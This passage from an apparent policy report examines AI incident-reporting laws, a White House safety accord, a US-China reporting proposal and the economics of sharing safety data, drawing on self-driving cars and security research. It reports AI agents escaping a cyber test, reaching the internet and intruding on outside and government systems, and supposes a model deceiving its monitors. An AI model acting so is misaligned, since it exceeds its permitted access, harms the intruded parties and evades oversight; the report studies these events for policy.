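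The European code fits the intrusion better because it specifically covers cyberattacks. But the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a model built only for OpenAI's internal research did most of the hacking.

A legal deadline would not have informed competitors any sooner. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. A warning that agents had reached the internet in May would have been more useful, but that event might not have been reportable.

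None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to pass it to other developers. California may share reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting in 2027, it must also publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes identifying details. Other companies can learn from the summary, but it may appear months after an incident, too late for them to check their own tests promptly for the same problem.

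The US military, by contrast, sends each satellite warning to the operators it concerns. California could similarly send a short alert that left out the reporting company's name. In July, it would have been enough to say that agents had escaped from a cyber test through a software server. The state would need staff who could recognise urgent reports and write alerts quickly.

### The White House accord

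According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two of the six are outside the Frontier Model Forum, and Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

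One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). July's intrusion fits that description of unexpected access. The published commitments cover preventing and monitoring such events, but not reporting them to the government or other developers.

The auditors could still make incidents harder to hide. An auditor with access to a company's records might have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May. A firm that audited several developers might also recognise the same weakness in two of them, although its contracts would probably stop it from telling one about the other. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors' work.

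### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It keeps its own information exchange separate from mandatory reporting, and told a workshop at the US standards agency in May 2026 that it was not involved in such reporting (Frontier Model Forum).

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline could slow voluntary warnings because it starts when the developer discovers an incident. Suppose an engineer tells counterparts at a rival company on 1 June that a model may have deceived its monitors, and the developer's lawyers decide on 20 June that the event was reportable. The engineer's message would be evidence that the company had discovered the incident by 1 June and missed the deadline. A cautious company would tell its engineers to check with a lawyer before warning anyone, which could delay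 the warning by days.

The Forum gives no example of a company that shared less because of a reporting duty. California's SB 53 requires reports in such narrow circumstances that most jailbreaks and near misses will never qualify. Fear of lawsuits probably deters companies from sharing ordinary warnings more than SB 53 does, and that fear would remain even if every reporting law were repealed.

Voluntary sharing also reaches only the companies that choose to take part. SpaceX is outside the Forum's exchange, but it must comply with SB 53 if its AI models and revenue are large enough. California used its legal powers to learn of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. American satellite regulators have likewise turned some voluntary practices into licence conditions.

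The Forum is right that a law covering every anomaly would produce many useless reports, which is a reason to keep the reporting duty narrow. California's duty is, if anything, too narrow, since it may not cover an intrusion by hundreds of agents. A better law would require a brief notice whenever a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems, even if nobody is hurt. It could also provide that a good-faith warning to another developer does not by itself start the reporting deadline. Companies would then have less reason to delay the warning, and prosecutors could still investigate the incident.

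### Incident reports between the United States and China

State and European laws can do little about an incident that begins in one country and causes damage in another whose government suspects an attack. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but it does not name the governments. An official who found such an intrusion might reasonably take it for espionage.

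A short policy brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, suggests that each government notify the other within 48 hours of a serious incident, using existing secure contact points. The notice would cover the model, the failure, its effects, whether the incident was under control and what would happen next. Because the two countries distrust each other, the brief recommends making reports voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

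An incident would qualify if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. These triggers are easier to apply than California's, and the financial one is far lower. But they may still miss the case that most needs explaining. An agent could quietly copy a government's health records without injuring anyone, breaking anything or causing a loss that can be measured in money.

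The brief also proposes that a working group of Chinese and American developers review the reports. They would then see the details of each other's failures, including what the models involved could do. American companies, which already accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models, would probably resist the working group more than the notices.

Contact points alone would not be enough either. In 2021 the United States had a designated Chinese contact for satellite warnings but sent no warning about the two Tiangong passes because it judged the risk too low. Similarly, the country whose model caused an AI incident may consider it minor while the affected country is alarmed. The channel would work better if the affected government could also ask questions and expect answers within hours.

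A government could answer briefly, confirming that the agents came from a company's test, that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that the company had stopped it. The other side would need some way to check this, such as the network addresses and times of the agents' activity, which it could compare with its own logs. It would not need the model's test scores or details of its training.

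## When safety data reveal what a company can do: self-driving cars and a model of incentives

Like AI developers, companies that build self-driving cars must choose whether to share safety data. A crash record can help a competitor avoid the same crash, but it can also help them build a better car. They rarely share such records, even though people who work with the data agree that sharing would help the whole industry.

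### Why self-driving car companies keep their crash data

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with crash and near-crash records, each at a different organisation. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised self-driving technology. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked participants how they handled safety data, what they thought of sharing it and what they would like to change, then sorted the answers into themes.

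All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One described test cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over. Privacy worried them less than the researchers had expected from earlier studies, because most of their companies already blur faces in recordings. Their main fear was that crash data would reveal how their company works. The data could show:

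- What the company treats as dangerous. One team looks for a person lying on the ground, because that is where a cyclist or motorcyclist is likely to end up after a serious collision.
- How it builds its software and sensors, including prototypes it has not released.
- Where its cars fail. Engineers collect images that the software misread, add similar ones to its training data and test it again, so the collection is also a list of weaknesses.
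- Who might be legally responsible, since some recordings show drivers breaking the law or looking at their phones.

Finding the important moments is also expensive, because cars record huge amounts of video and nothing in the raw recordings marks the dangerous seconds. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data. A rival that received the labeled data would get that work for free.

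"Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one interviewee said. Many interviewees thought their own company led in some part of the work, and several could be right, since companies can lead in different parts. But none reported using outside safety data to design their cars. This is partly because the best data are not public, so companies also have little experience to support their fear of helping rivals by sharing data.

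Sandhaus had expected companies' data to have more in common. "Everyone really has some niche, homegrown data set," he says in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could*. If a company's data suit mainly its own tools, a rival might gain less from them than the company fears, but the rival would also learn less about safety.

The researchers propose several remedies, none of which the study tested. Companies could describe a dangerous situation in a shared simulator, where others could test their own software without seeing the original recording. They could also agree on common safety tests, or give limited data to universities, which would publish what others need to check the results. Several interviewees were more open to working with universities, because this would improve their company's reputation without exposing much to competitors. The researchers also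 want lawmakers to separate the safety knowledge that companies must share from the design knowledge they may keep, and to help pay for preparing the data.

Twelve interviews can uncover a reason for secrecy but can't show how common it is. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, so people unusually willing to talk may be overrepresented. The interviews also reflect a Western point of view, and nobody observed the interviewees at work to check their accounts. The participants were engineers, researchers and technical managers, but lawyers and executives often have the final say on releasing data. An engineer may know exactly what a recording would reveal and still misjudge how much money the company would lose by releasing it.

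### What American regulators require

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. It served the first order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA looks for patterns in the reports that could point to a safety defect. It has since streamlined the requirements to reduce companies' work and focus on the most important safety information.

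The reports can lead to repairs. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without leaving enough room for other cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The company had to update the software by the end of the month.

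The reports are less useful for comparing companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes them as the only national archive for tracking the safety of self-driving cars, but notes that they omit miles driven. Avride said its incidents had become less frequent relative to its mileage, but nobody can check this from the crash reports alone. Using mileage data, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities.

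Companies also make mistakes in their reports. NHTSA says some reported driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver's attention, as automated driving systems, or the reverse. It has been working with them to correct the errors.

Engineers need more detail than regulators collect to learn from another company's crashes. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, even the most comprehensive public datasets lack the car's speed at impact and a detailed record of how it moved. A competitor who read about Avride's crashes would learn that lane changes were a problem, but not what the software had detected or why the car changed lanes. The mandatory reports therefore omit most of what the interviewees wanted to keep secret, but competitors learn little from them.

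### A simple model of the decision to share

A simple model can show how the benefits and costs of sharing fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each company weighs four quantities:

- s is what the company gains when others act on its data.
- b is what it gains from receiving their data.
- c is the cost of preparing and sending its own data.
- k is the competitive loss when rivals learn from its data.

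A company that decides on its own whether to share gets nothing extra from others in return, so it ignores b. It shares if

s > c + k

An enforced exchange has a reciprocity condition, as Stargaze does, so b also depends on contributing. The company then shares if

s + b > c + k

The table applies both rules to a satellite's trajectory, a jailbreak, and a finding about what an unreleased AI model can do. The last row is a shortened version of that finding.

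| Information | s | b | c | k | Net gain from sharing alone | Net gain in an enforced exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Capability finding | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | −8 | −3 |
| Redacted capability finding | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The satellite operator shares its trajectory even if nobody else does. The AI developer shares the jailbreak only in an enforced exchange, and even then keeps the full capability finding to itself.

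If two developers share jailbreaks, each gains 3. If one keeps receiving them but stops contributing, it gains 5 and the other loses 2. Each developer does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement does not solve it unless the agreement is enforced, so that a company that withholds loses something.

Redaction can make the capability finding worth sharing. A developer could warn that one of its models can break into company networks without human help, but leave out the model's exact score, how it acquired the ability and when it will go on sale. In the example, this lowers k from 8 to 3, but b also falls from 5 to 4 because the developer receives less detail from the others. Sharing the redacted warning brings a total benefit of 5 at a total cost of 4.

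That margin is small. If the redaction took lawyers so long that c rose from 1 to 2, the developer would only break even. Redaction could also reduce s, since others can do less with a vague warning.

A developer's beliefs about the value of its rivals' data matter as much as the true value. Suppose a developer thinks its rivals' jailbreaks are worth only 2 to it, when they are really worth 5. It expects to break even in the jailbreak exchange, so it has no reason to join. If every developer believes it is ahead, as many of the car engineers did about some part of their work, they could all turn down an exchange that would benefit them.

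### What economists found about sharing security information

Economists studied a similar decision in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to warn each other about computer attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. In the model, a firm is less likely to suffer a breach if it spends more or if the other firm shares more of what it has learned.

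In one of their examples, the probability of a breach is

1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the other firm's spending multiplied by the share of its knowledge that it passes on. If a breach would cost 100, a firm on its own does best by spending 9. Its probability of a breach is then one in ten, so its expected loss is 10 and its total cost is 19. If an agreement forces both firms to pass on three quarters of their knowledge, each does best by spending 4. The probability falls to one in twenty, and each firm's total cost falls to 9.

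Each firm can do even better by cheating. If the first firm stops sharing but the second continues, the second goes back to spending 9. The first firm then has more to learn from, and its total cost falls to about 6.2, while the second firm's cost rises to 19. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

This happens even though sharing costs nothing in their model and gives a rival no competitive advantage. They assume that a firm's profits don't rise when the other firm suffers a breach, and acknowledge that such a rise alone would be a reason to withhold information. In terms of the simple model above, c and k are both zero. The firms still don't share on their own because s is zero or negative, since a partner that receives help spends less and so has less useful information to share in return.

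Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak that would frighten its customers. But customers may trust both firms more if they know the firms cooperate. If this gain in trust is large enough, the firms share some information voluntarily.

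Surprisingly, firms whose products are closer substitutes may share more. When one firm shares, the other firm's product becomes more attractive to customers, so the other firm can raise its price instead of undercutting its rival. The firm that shared can then charge more too. Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing still leaves society better off overall, but warn that firms might use the exchange to agree on prices.

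| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing when firms are free to choose | None | Some, if cooperation raises demand enough |
| Effect of more sharing on security spending | Lower or unchanged | Usually higher |
| Effect of closer competition | Left out | Usually more sharing |
| Sharing compared with what is best for society | Too little | Too little |

The main difference comes from what firms gain by helping each other. Gordon and colleagues consider only the costs of breaches and of preventing them, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose let cooperation bring in more customers. Gal-Or and Ghose's hopeful result depends on this gain. In their model, neither firm would share anything if sharing lowered demand for the other firm's product.

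Customers are unlikely to reward an AI developer for sharing jailbreaks if they can't tell whether it does. Because the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish how much each member contributes, a developer can gain trust by joining and then contribute little.

Neither paper has a close equivalent of a capability finding, from which a rival can learn what to build next. The closest case is a version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model in which shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer. The rival can then cut its prices, which gives both firms less reason to share. An AI developer has even more to lose if a warning helps a rival build a model that is better as well as cheaper.

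### Who gains from a warning

The trajectory has a high s because sharing it protects the operator's own satellite, even if nobody sends a file back.

A jailbreak warning mostly protects people outside the AI companies. Suppose Google finds a jailbreak, fixes its own model and doesn't tell OpenAI. If criminals then use the jailbreak on OpenAI's model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Google would gain little from preventing the attack beyond a lower risk of stricter rules for the industry, which is why s is only 1 in the example.

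Self-driving cars are closer to AI than satellites are, in that a warning from one company would mostly protect people on the road near another company's cars.

Governments or the companies themselves could change these incentives. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of an exchange for the losses the others suffer from breaches, then paying back a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone cooperated. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own. But the exchange would need to know every member's losses and likelihood of a breach. That would be very difficult for AI misuse, because the victim is often outside the exchange and there is no agreed way to estimate the risk from a jailbreak.

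A legal penalty for withholding a serious warning would be simpler. It would have the same effect as a higher s, because developers would lose more by staying silent. But a court would have to establish what the developer knew and when, which could make engineers reluctant to write anything down.

### Whether others can detect withholding

The simple model assumes that an exchange can always tell who has failed to contribute. In practice it may catch only some of them. If p is the probability that the exchange catches a company that withholds and cuts it off, the company shares when

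s + pb > c + k

For the jailbreak, p has to be above 40%. For the redacted capability finding, it has to be above 75%, because the developer gains so little from sharing that even a modest chance of getting away with not sharing is tempting. For the trajectory, p does not matter, because the operator would share anyway.

Withheld information is again easier to detect with satellites, because outsiders can check a published path by radar but cannot see a developer's internal test results. An AI exchange is therefore least likely to detect when developers withhold information about capabilities, which is where detection is most needed.

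Auditors could raise p by comparing a developer's internal records with what it sent to the exchange. They would not have to show the records to anyone else, so this would add little to k. They could check a sample of tests instead of all of them. But a developer could still skip tests that might produce an awkward result, or record a result so vaguely that it didn't seem to require a warning.

### When the warning itself is dangerous

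Unlike a Starlink trajectory, a working jailbreak isn't safe to publish, because criminals could use it before other companies fix their models. A developer has to choose whom to warn, and each additional recipient could leak the warning.

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 5% if a developer sends the jailbreak to five companies, and about 26% if it sends it to 30. A large exchange protects more models but is harder to keep secure, so admitting every small developer to the full exchange could make some warnings too dangerous to send. The smaller developers could instead receive a tested fix, or a filter that blocks the attack without explaining how it works, though a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct the attack from either.

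The danger falls once most developers have fixed the problem. By then the jailbreak is also less useful as a warning, but researchers can still study it to learn why the safeguards failed.

### Military satellites

Sharing trajectories can sometimes be harmful. A rival that knows a spy satellite's planned path can work out when to hide equipment from its cameras. A series of manoeuvres close to another country's satellite can reveal how precisely the operator can steer and what it wants to inspect.

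In the simple model, an operator with s = 5 and c = 1 shares its trajectory unilaterally only if k is below 4. In an enforced exchange with b = 5, it shares if k is below 9. A military that has its own tracking network would gain less from other operators' data. If its b were 2, it would share only if k were below 6, so with a k of 8 it would stay out of the exchange, even though sharing would make its satellite less likely to hit another.

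How safe it is to share data therefore depends on what they reveal, not on whether they come from a satellite or an AI model. A commercial operator's flight plan and a list of criminals' network addresses are both fairly safe to give to a competitor, unlike a spy satellite's flight plan or the test results of an unreleased AI model.

### Sharing warnings without revealing capabilities

Developers can lower k by removing sensitive details before sharing, or by controlling how recipients use the information. Most of these methods also make the information less useful. When s and c are equal, as they are for the AI examples, an enforced exchange works only if b is greater than k. Removing a detail therefore helps if it reduces the competitive loss by more than it reduces the benefit.

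A neutral intermediary could receive warnings, remove the sender's name and pass on only what each recipient needs. It could also notice which companies never contribute. A university could do this, and the interviewees' comments suggest that working with one might improve a company's reputation. But removing the name offers weak protection in a small industry. If only two or three companies could have built a model with a certain ability, rivals can probably guess which one sent the warning, and even if they can't, they learn that a model with that ability exists.

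The intermediary also has to keep secrets, which early computer-security exchanges did not always do. Gal-Or and Ghose report that Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003, accusing it of passing the company's reports of software flaws to third parties that included potential competitors. A hacker also intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. An AI exchange would be an even more attractive target if it stored working jailbreaks from every leading developer.

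Limits on use, like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, apply after a company receives a warning, and they work best for information that only a few people need. For example, a company could show a jailbreak to its security team but not to the staff who decide what to train next. A capability finding is harder to contain because the main lesson may be that something is possible, and an executive who has heard this can't forget it when planning research.

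Matching hashed indicators lets companies find suspicious accounts they have in common without exchanging full customer lists. But ordinary hashes protect some information poorly. The older and still common format for network addresses allows only about 4.3 billion of them, so a recipient could hash every one and work out which were on the list. More advanced methods prevent this by letting two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only the matches. Those methods are useful for tracking down criminals and people who copy models, but they don't help with a new capability, because a rival's list usually has nothing to match it with.

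Aggregation hides each company's figures in a total. An intermediary could report how many times AI agents escaped from tests across the industry, without naming the developers. With only three contributors, though, each could subtract its own number and learn the sum of the other two. The intermediary would also need to report the number of test runs, or the total would have the same weakness as the crash reports without mileage. Aggregated figures could help a government see whether the problem is growing, but they would do little to help engineers prevent escapes, because even an accurate rate would not show how the agents got out.

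Delay reduces k because a rival has less time to catch up before the model goes on sale. But it helps only if the value of the warning, b, falls more slowly than the value of the secret, k. Suppose k starts at 8 and b at 5. If both halve each month, k stays larger and delay never makes the capability exchange worthwhile. If k halves while b falls by only a quarter each month, then after two months k is 2 and b is about 2.8, and the developers would share. Delay could therefore work for the analysis of an old incident, which may still teach engineers something a year later, but not for a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

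Developers could also share a test without saying how their own models performed on it, much like the shared simulator that Sandhaus and colleagues propose for dangerous road situations. A developer that discovered its model could break into a certain kind of network would give the others a safe copy of that network, and each would privately test its own model on it. A rival whose model broke in would know it needed stronger safeguards, while a rival whose model failed could run the test again on its next model.

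The rivals would still learn something, because a developer rarely builds a difficult test without a reason. A company could also train its model to pass the test instead of using it only to check for danger. The developer could make its own results harder to guess by including several tests its models fail along with the one they pass.
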